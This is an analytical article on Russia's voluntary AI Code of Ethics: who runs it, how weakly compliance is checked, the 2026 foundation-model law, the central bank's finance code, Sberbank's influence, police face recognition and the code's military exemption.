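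As the secretariat, the Alliance arranges meetings, keeps the minutes, runs the votes and maintains the register. Seven working groups do much of the drafting. Three work on the code in general (risk assessment, best practice and its effectiveness), and four work on medicine, education, justice and journalism.

The Commission's first recommendation was on the trolley problem for self-driving cars, the question of whom a car should put at risk when it cannot avoid a crash. Others cover recommender systems, the transparency of algorithms and digital replicas of people. There are also declarations on generative AI and on the responsible export of technology.

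AI Alliance Russia's *Guiding principles for General-Purpose Robots* gives specific, voluntary guidance for civilian robots that can do many kinds of work, including humanoid ones. Under these principles, developers should build in an emergency shutdown that the user can reach and make sure a robot does not injure anyone by collapsing when it switches off. Only humans should make final decisions that carry substantial risks to people's rights. A robot should be able to explain its actions in language the user understands.

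The robot guidelines are stricter on discrimination than the code, which covers only intentional discrimination. They require a robot's actions to be free from its developers' biases and stereotypes. They also prohibit robots that satisfy sexual needs or needs for "emotional intimacy", or that create an illusion of intimacy. Read broadly, this ban could cover a robot that keeps a lonely pensioner company, but it does not apply to a chatbot that does the same thing, because a chatbot has no body.

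The advice on jobs is harder to apply. One clause states that robots shall not take over roles that people wish to keep, which, taken literally, would let any worker refuse to be replaced. The section on employment, which employers would presumably follow instead, is much less demanding. Employers should assess the effect on the right to work in each case, and the guidelines encourage them to retrain the people whom robots replace and, ideally, help them find new jobs.

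The White Paper, the Commission's longest publication, came out at AI Journey in 2024 and discusses 42 ethical issues. The Global Digital Forum says more than 90 experts helped create it, but the printed credits (Neznamov, Krainov and colleagues) list about 30 contributors, mostly from universities, medicine and law, including a judge from the Amur region. Three of the four editors work at Sberbank and the fourth, the scientific editor, works at Yandex. The book draws on a fairly wide range of expertise, but employees of the two biggest AI developers in the Alliance made the final decisions on the text.

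A separate code of ethics for AI in medicine and healthcare followed, with a signing ceremony on 25 April 2025. The main code's introduction provides for such sector-specific documents. Andrey Vorobyov, who runs a medical technology company, leads the working group on medicine. Its members include people from Webiomed, Cels and SberMedII, which sell AI to hospitals, as well as researchers from HSE University, Kazan State Medical University and a medical research centre in Tomsk. There is good reason to include vendors, since they know how these systems fail. But they also have an interest in rules they can meet cheaply, and the group has no listed patient representative to argue for stricter ones.

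### Do signatories comply?

There is no public evidence of whether signatories follow the code. The Commission has a working group to develop criteria for compliance and then assess signatories against them. Andrey Kuleshov, an analyst at the Center for Global IT Cooperation, heads it, and the other members come from Sberbank, the software company Naumen, the Skolkovo Foundation and other signatories. The Commission must also send the Supervisory Council an annual report on how signatories apply the code. No public record of an annual report, an assessment of a signatory or an expulsion has been found.

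The Global Digital Forum's summary states that every signatory appoints an ethics officer. This cannot be right if it includes associates, who have no access to the system of ethics officers. The published lists don't show whether full signatories have appointed them.

Complaints have produced little public evidence. Anyone can use a form on the code's website to report an unethical use of AI, and the Commission promises to reply and to publish its answers to the most important and frequent questions. By April 2026 the site had two answers, the advice on whether people should always know that they are dealing with AI and a recommendation to check what generative AI produces against primary sources. Both are general, and neither concerns a particular company. The Commission may have settled individual complaints in private, but other signatories cannot learn from those.

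The Commission has been more open about praise. Its rules allow it to recommend leading organisations for rewards, and the annual AI Ethics Forum has held an awards ceremony since 2023. Awards can encourage good practice among companies that already care about it, but they don't replace checks on other companies.

The absence of expulsions is weak evidence of how signatories behave, because the Alliance does not seem to check the register closely even for simple matters. Rosbank merged into T-Bank at the start of 2025 but was still on the register that October. The Commission's rules make such a reorganisation a ground for removal, and applying them would not have required anyone to judge the bank's ethics.

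## Whether a voluntary code constrains anyone

Supporters of the code have each made parts of an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. AI changes faster than parliament can write laws about it.
2. Developers know their systems well enough to write rules that work in practice.
3. Signatories have reasons to follow the rules, because their reputation is at stake and because joining "may be taken into account" when they seek support.
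4. So a code improves how companies behave, without binding law.

On the day of the first signing, Natalya Kasperskaya, president of the cybersecurity group InfoWatch, said that the code "was developed and signed in order to remove some of these risks", according to TASS's *AI Code of Ethics will help eliminate risks*. InfoWatch is a signatory.

The chair of the code's Commission makes a more modest claim. In *What is “Regulatory Path” for Russia?*, Neznamov, Chache and Churilova (2025) describe a "hybrid" of law, ethics and technical standards, in which the code is only one part. All three work at Sberbank. Their claim is easier to defend because it doesn't rely on the code alone to constrain behaviour, but it does depend on effective laws.

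### Is the law too slow?

Valentin Malykh, who heads the language-model centre at MTS's AI company, told the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta in October 2026 that a new leading model had appeared about every ten days the year before and now appeared every week. By comparison, a bill took about half a year on average to get through the last Duma, the lower house of parliament. AI is also used in industries that each have their own rules, and nobody could rewrite all those rules quickly.

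The Duma passed Russia's first AI law in two days. It approved all three readings by 8 July 2026, as CNews reported, and Putin signed it on 26 July. Preparing the law took much longer, because the digital ministry wrote a draft that the government then heavily reworked. Still, parliament can clearly move fast when the government wants it to.

Russia had also had earlier chances to pass an AI law, so its lack of one in 2021 was partly a choice. A company belonging to Dmitry Grishin, a co-founder of Mail.ru, proposed a law on robots in 2016, five years before the code, and other proposals followed in 2017 and 2018. Neznamov and colleagues write that the early drafts were mainly meant to start a discussion.

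Many useful rules don't have to change with each new model, which also weakens the argument from speed. A rule about who pays when a bank's system wrongly refuses a loan, for example, would still apply when the bank changed models. Since 2023, Russian law has required websites to tell users when the sites use recommender algorithms, while the code's clause on disclosure is not binding. Sergey Karpovich of the IT group T1 proposes putting principles and liability in a framework law and leaving technical requirements to by-laws, which are easier to update.

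Yulia Kharitonova, a law professor at Moscow State University, considers it premature to write even the principles of AI regulation into legislation. Roman Kazykhanov, strategy director at Kokoc Group, doubts that legislators can foresee the risks at all, because people keep inventing new uses for the same systems. That unpredictability is a good reason to avoid detailed technical rules but a weaker reason to leave liability undefined, since uncertainty about future harm makes it more important to know who will pay for it.

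Developers seem less worried about regulation than one would expect from the argument. Neznamov and colleagues cite surveys by a government AI centre and a state pollster in which the share of developers who saw regulation as a major obstacle fell from 35 per cent in 2021 to 22 per cent in 2023.

### What the 2026 law leaves to the code

The new law, No. 243-FZ, regulates only large foundation models, meaning programs with at least a billion parameters that can do many different tasks. Its main purpose is to promote Russian models, and it creates two favoured categories, "sovereign" and "national". Both need a Russian developer and data centres in Russia, and must conform to "traditional spiritual and moral values". Of the two, only national models may contain open foreign components.

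The law's general provisions took effect on 1 September 2026. From 1 March 2027, developers of sovereign and national models must also take security measures, set rules for operating the model and keep technical documentation. Large platforms must let users label AI-generated content, but labelling is voluntary. Kurbanov and Mikheeva (2026), in *Russia adopted its first AI law*, note that the authorities have not yet introduced specific penalties for breaking the law.

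Roman Mezentsev, an independent expert on banking technology, told Rossiyskaya Gazeta that the law proclaims a risk-based approach but doesn't sort risks into categories. He said it also doesn't specify whether the user, the company that deployed the model or the original developer pays when false information made up by the model causes damage. Nor does it give people a right to have a human review a decision, such as a refusal of credit. According to Mezentsev, earlier versions of the bill contained some requirements of this kind.

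The law therefore replaces very little of the code. On 14 September 2026, two weeks after the law came into force, Deputy Prime Minister Chernyshenko was still quoting the code at a youth festival. According to RT, he quoted its statement that responsibility for decisions based on AI's recommendations must remain with a human. The law does not yet specify who bears that responsibility.

Further legislation could turn much more of the code into law. The law firm BGP describes a broader bill, published on 18 March 2026, that covers the development, introduction and use of AI systems. In October a group of experts published a draft law "On the safe use of AI systems". It would create a register of trusted systems, let users refuse to deal with AI in certain cases and require human review of significant decisions. If parliament passed it, several of the code's recommendations would become legal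 duties.

More rules are on the way. In October, the digital ministry was preparing six government resolutions to fill in the details of the July law. The State Duma reported that its speaker, Vyacheslav Volodin, had promised that deputies would return to the law's main provisions before the end of the year.

### A second code and two more councils

In July 2025 the Bank of Russia, the country's central bank, sent financial institutions its own advisory Code of Ethics for AI in Finance, announced in *Five principles for using AI* (2025). The code's principles are human-centricity, fairness, transparency, security and responsible risk management. Customers should learn when they are dealing with AI and be able to refuse it. The national code is more cautious on both points.

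Stanislav Korop, a director at the central bank, called soft regulation the most appropriate option for the Russian market "at the current stage". This is probably the best outside support for the Alliance's position, since the central bank could have written binding rules instead. However, banks have a strong reason to listen to an institution that licenses and inspects them, so even if the financial code works, a code run by an industry association might not. The central bank's announcement doesn't mention the national code, and Sberbank now has to follow both.

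The presidential commission on AI, by contrast, is concerned with developing the technology. Gref attended its second meeting, on 15 July 2026, according to the Kremlin. The chairs were Maxim Oreshkin of the Presidential Administration and Dmitry Grigorenko, the deputy prime minister who had overseen work on the AI law. On 26 November Putin removed Grigorenko, who had by then left the government, and added Chernyshenko, RT reported. Chernyshenko's appointment gave the code a prominent supporter on the commission, but it is too early to tell whether this will change anything.

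An Advisory Council on AI ethics with representatives of Russia's traditional religions has held its first organisational meeting, according to the code's website, *AI Ethics Code*. The council could become important if the government consulted it on whether a model conforms to traditional values. Tatyana Matveeva of the Presidential Administration said at the Global Digital Forum in October 2026 that the by-laws on cultural and spiritual values were still being prepared, Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported.

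For now, these bodies and documents sit beside the code. The October draft is the one most likely to absorb it.

### Who writes and supervises the rules

Developers are better placed than legislators to work out where an error arose in an AI system and which precautions would be wasted. Denis Astafyev, who runs an investment fund and a financial technology platform, described a typical chain to Rossiyskaya Gazeta: one company builds a model, another adapts it and a user acts on the result. An error can arise at any stage. Astafyev wants monitoring, records of failures and repeated checks for medical AI, but thinks the same procedures would only add costs for a greeting-card generator.

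But the same people have an interest in mild rules. Sberbank is the clearest case. Its first deputy chairman, Vedyakhin, chairs the Alliance's supervisory board, and Neznamov, one of its managing directors, chairs the code's Commission. Employees of Sberbank or its subsidiaries sit on at least five of the Commission's seven working groups. Sberbank has signed the code, and Neznamov belongs to the group that is supposed to assess whether signatories comply.

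Sberbank has only one of the Commission's 23 seats, so it cannot outvote the other members. Six members work at universities, including a law professor from St Petersburg and a philosopher from HSE University. One member, Elena Avakyan, is a vice-president of the Guild of Russian Lawyers. Yandex, which competes with Sberbank in language models, also has a seat, as do MTS and VimpelCom. These members can resist a rule that favours Sberbank over its rivals, but they have less reason to resist one that is lenient towards all developers. Most of the companies would benefit from such a rule, and the academics and lawyers would have to object on behalf of people who have no representative on the Commission.

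The new law may increase the largest developers' influence over ethical rules for AI. According to the law firm Firm.One, developers of sovereign and national models will receive support that includes the opportunity to help write these rules. Rossiyskaya Gazeta reports that Roman Kuznetsov, a digital ministry official, gave YandexGPT and Sberbank's GigaChat as examples of the two categories. So the state is offering Yandex and Sberbank, already the most prominent companies on the Commission, a further say in the rules as a form of industrial support. Leading technology companies also discussed the law's by-laws with the regulator in August.

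Binding law would not necessarily solve this problem. Large companies can afford expert reviews, tests and lawyers, but the same requirements could ruin small developers, so strict rules could strengthen the biggest firms. Firm.One already advises developers of large models to check whether they count as dominant under competition law, because entering the market is so expensive. The better remedy is to bring in people with different interests, whether or not the rules are voluntary.

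### What a signatory stands to gain or lose

Concern for its reputation can restrain a company only if outsiders can tell good conduct from bad. Without published assessments of signatories, a customer who wants an ethical supplier learns only that a company has signed the code.

Archpriest Alexander Abramov, secretary of the Russian Orthodox Church's commission on bioethics, told the magazine Expert in July 2026 that technology companies are racing to make money. He said they see little point in reworking a complicated system each time an ethical problem appears, especially if their competitors won't do the same. He was talking about AI companies in general, not the code, and he thinks states could oblige developers to rebuild their models.

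A shared code is one possible answer to this problem. If every large competitor accepts the same rules, none of them loses by spending money on safety. Most of the large Russian companies needed for this have signed the code. But each also has to believe that the others are keeping their word, which requires some kind of inspection. Otherwise a company can sign, save the money and keep the same reputation as a rival that paid for an audit.

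The promise about support measures adds little. According to the code's website, organisations that sign can raise ethical problems, help draft recommendations and join the country's largest institute for self-regulation in AI "on equal terms" with leading companies. The website doesn't offer them grants or contracts. Its long list of past events is mostly signings, with some awards and recommendations, and includes no case of an organisation gaining money by joining or losing money because of a breach.

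Parliament could have used the 2026 law to give the clause some force by making membership of the code a condition of state support, or at least a point in an applicant's favour. Neither Firm.One nor Kurbanov and Mikheeva list membership among the conditions for sovereign or national status, which concern ownership, data, technology and values. The government may still add it in the by-laws. As things stand, a developer has a much stronger financial reason to prove that its model is Russian than to prove that it follows the code.

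People harmed by AI gain little from the code either. In October 2026, the news agency NIA Federation published a column complaining that automated fraud checks block honest customers' money, often with no appeal, and that the law doesn't settle who is liable for harm caused by AI. The blocks must be due partly to the central bank's 12 criteria for suspicious transfers, not only to AI. Whatever the cause, a customer of a signatory bank could complain to the Commission, but it cannot order the bank to release the money.

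### Face recognition by the police

Police work is civil rather than military, so police use of face recognition falls within the code's general scope. The European Court of Human Rights examined an example in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a prosecuted protester. Police found pictures of the journey on social media, identified Glukhin and arrested him in the metro a week later. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles for failing to give notice of a one-person demonstration.

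The police records did not mention face recognition. The European Court inferred its use from how quickly the police had identified Glukhin and because the government gave no other explanation. It ruled unanimously that Russia had violated his rights to private life and freedom of expression. Russia had left the Council of Europe by then and no longer carries out the Court's judgments.

The arrest came two years before the first signing, so it isn't evidence that the code failed. If the police identified a peaceful protester from a photograph today, that would seem a clear breach of clause 1.1, which treats human rights as the highest value. But the police could argue that they were enforcing Russian law, as clause 1.3 requires, and that the code applies only where the law leaves a gap. The Commission could not settle the dispute, because its rules exclude ministries' use of the code from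 its remit, and the police are part of the Interior Ministry.

VisionLabs and NtechLab, two of Russia's best-known face-recognition companies, have both signed the code, and Moscow has used NtechLab's software in its camera network. Clause 2.3 requires them to prevent or limit morally unacceptable consequences that they can reasonably foresee. A supplier could reply that it sells a tool for finding criminals and missing children and cannot control whom the police look for. That defence is weaker since the 2023 judgment, because a supplier that has read it can foresee the same use again. The supplier could at least ask for a contract that forbids searches for peaceful protesters.

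The Commission could recommend such a contract without any new powers, though none of the recommendations listed on its website is about face recognition. Its working group on justice could be a place to start. Dmitry Markov of VisionLabs is a member, which gives a supplier a say in any such advice, but the group also includes a judge and practising lawyers, and Avakyan leads it. The group's task is AI "in justice", and it is unclear whether this covers the police as well as the courts.

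The Alliance's best reply, and a fair one, is that restraining the police is a job for the law, and no industry code anywhere could do it. But the 2026 law will probably not restrain them either. A face-recognition system usually performs one task, so it is unlikely to count as a large foundation model. The bill at first reading also allowed separate laws and presidential acts to set special rules for police investigations and public order, according to the Moskva news agency. Russian personal data law covers biometrics but lets the police process them without consent.

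A stronger rule is under discussion. On 30 September 2026 Talia Khabrieva, who directs the government's institute of legislation, proposed three principles for AI in public administration. Officials would make every decision that calls for discretion, the responsible agency would be presumed liable for automated decisions, and citizens could demand that a human consider their case. NIA Federation's column welcomed the idea but called the principles too declarative, partly because officials tend to trust the machine. Even so, a presumption of liability would give someone like Glukhin an agency to pursue in court, which the code does not.

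### Companies that also serve the army

Like the European Union's AI Act, the code excludes military AI, and supporters can argue that weapons belong under the laws of war rather than an industry code. But the EU exempts a system only where its use is exclusively military or for defence or national security, so a dual-use system stays covered when a civilian company uses it. The Russian code is limited to exclusively civil uses. Read literally, it would stop applying to a navigation program for delivery drones as soon as the developer also sold the program to the army.

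The drafters may not have intended this. A more sensible reading would apply the code to each civil use of a system, regardless of who else buys it. But the Commission would have to adopt that reading publicly before a customer could rely on it.

Even then, readers would learn little from the signature of a company with a large military business. Rosatom, one of the first signatories, builds nuclear power stations and also makes Russia's nuclear weapons. The public register lists organisations rather than products, so readers cannot tell which of a signatory's AI systems the code covers. Abramov warns that closed military and dual-use systems are beyond public control, although they too are unpredictable and dangerous. His warning applies equally to signatories.
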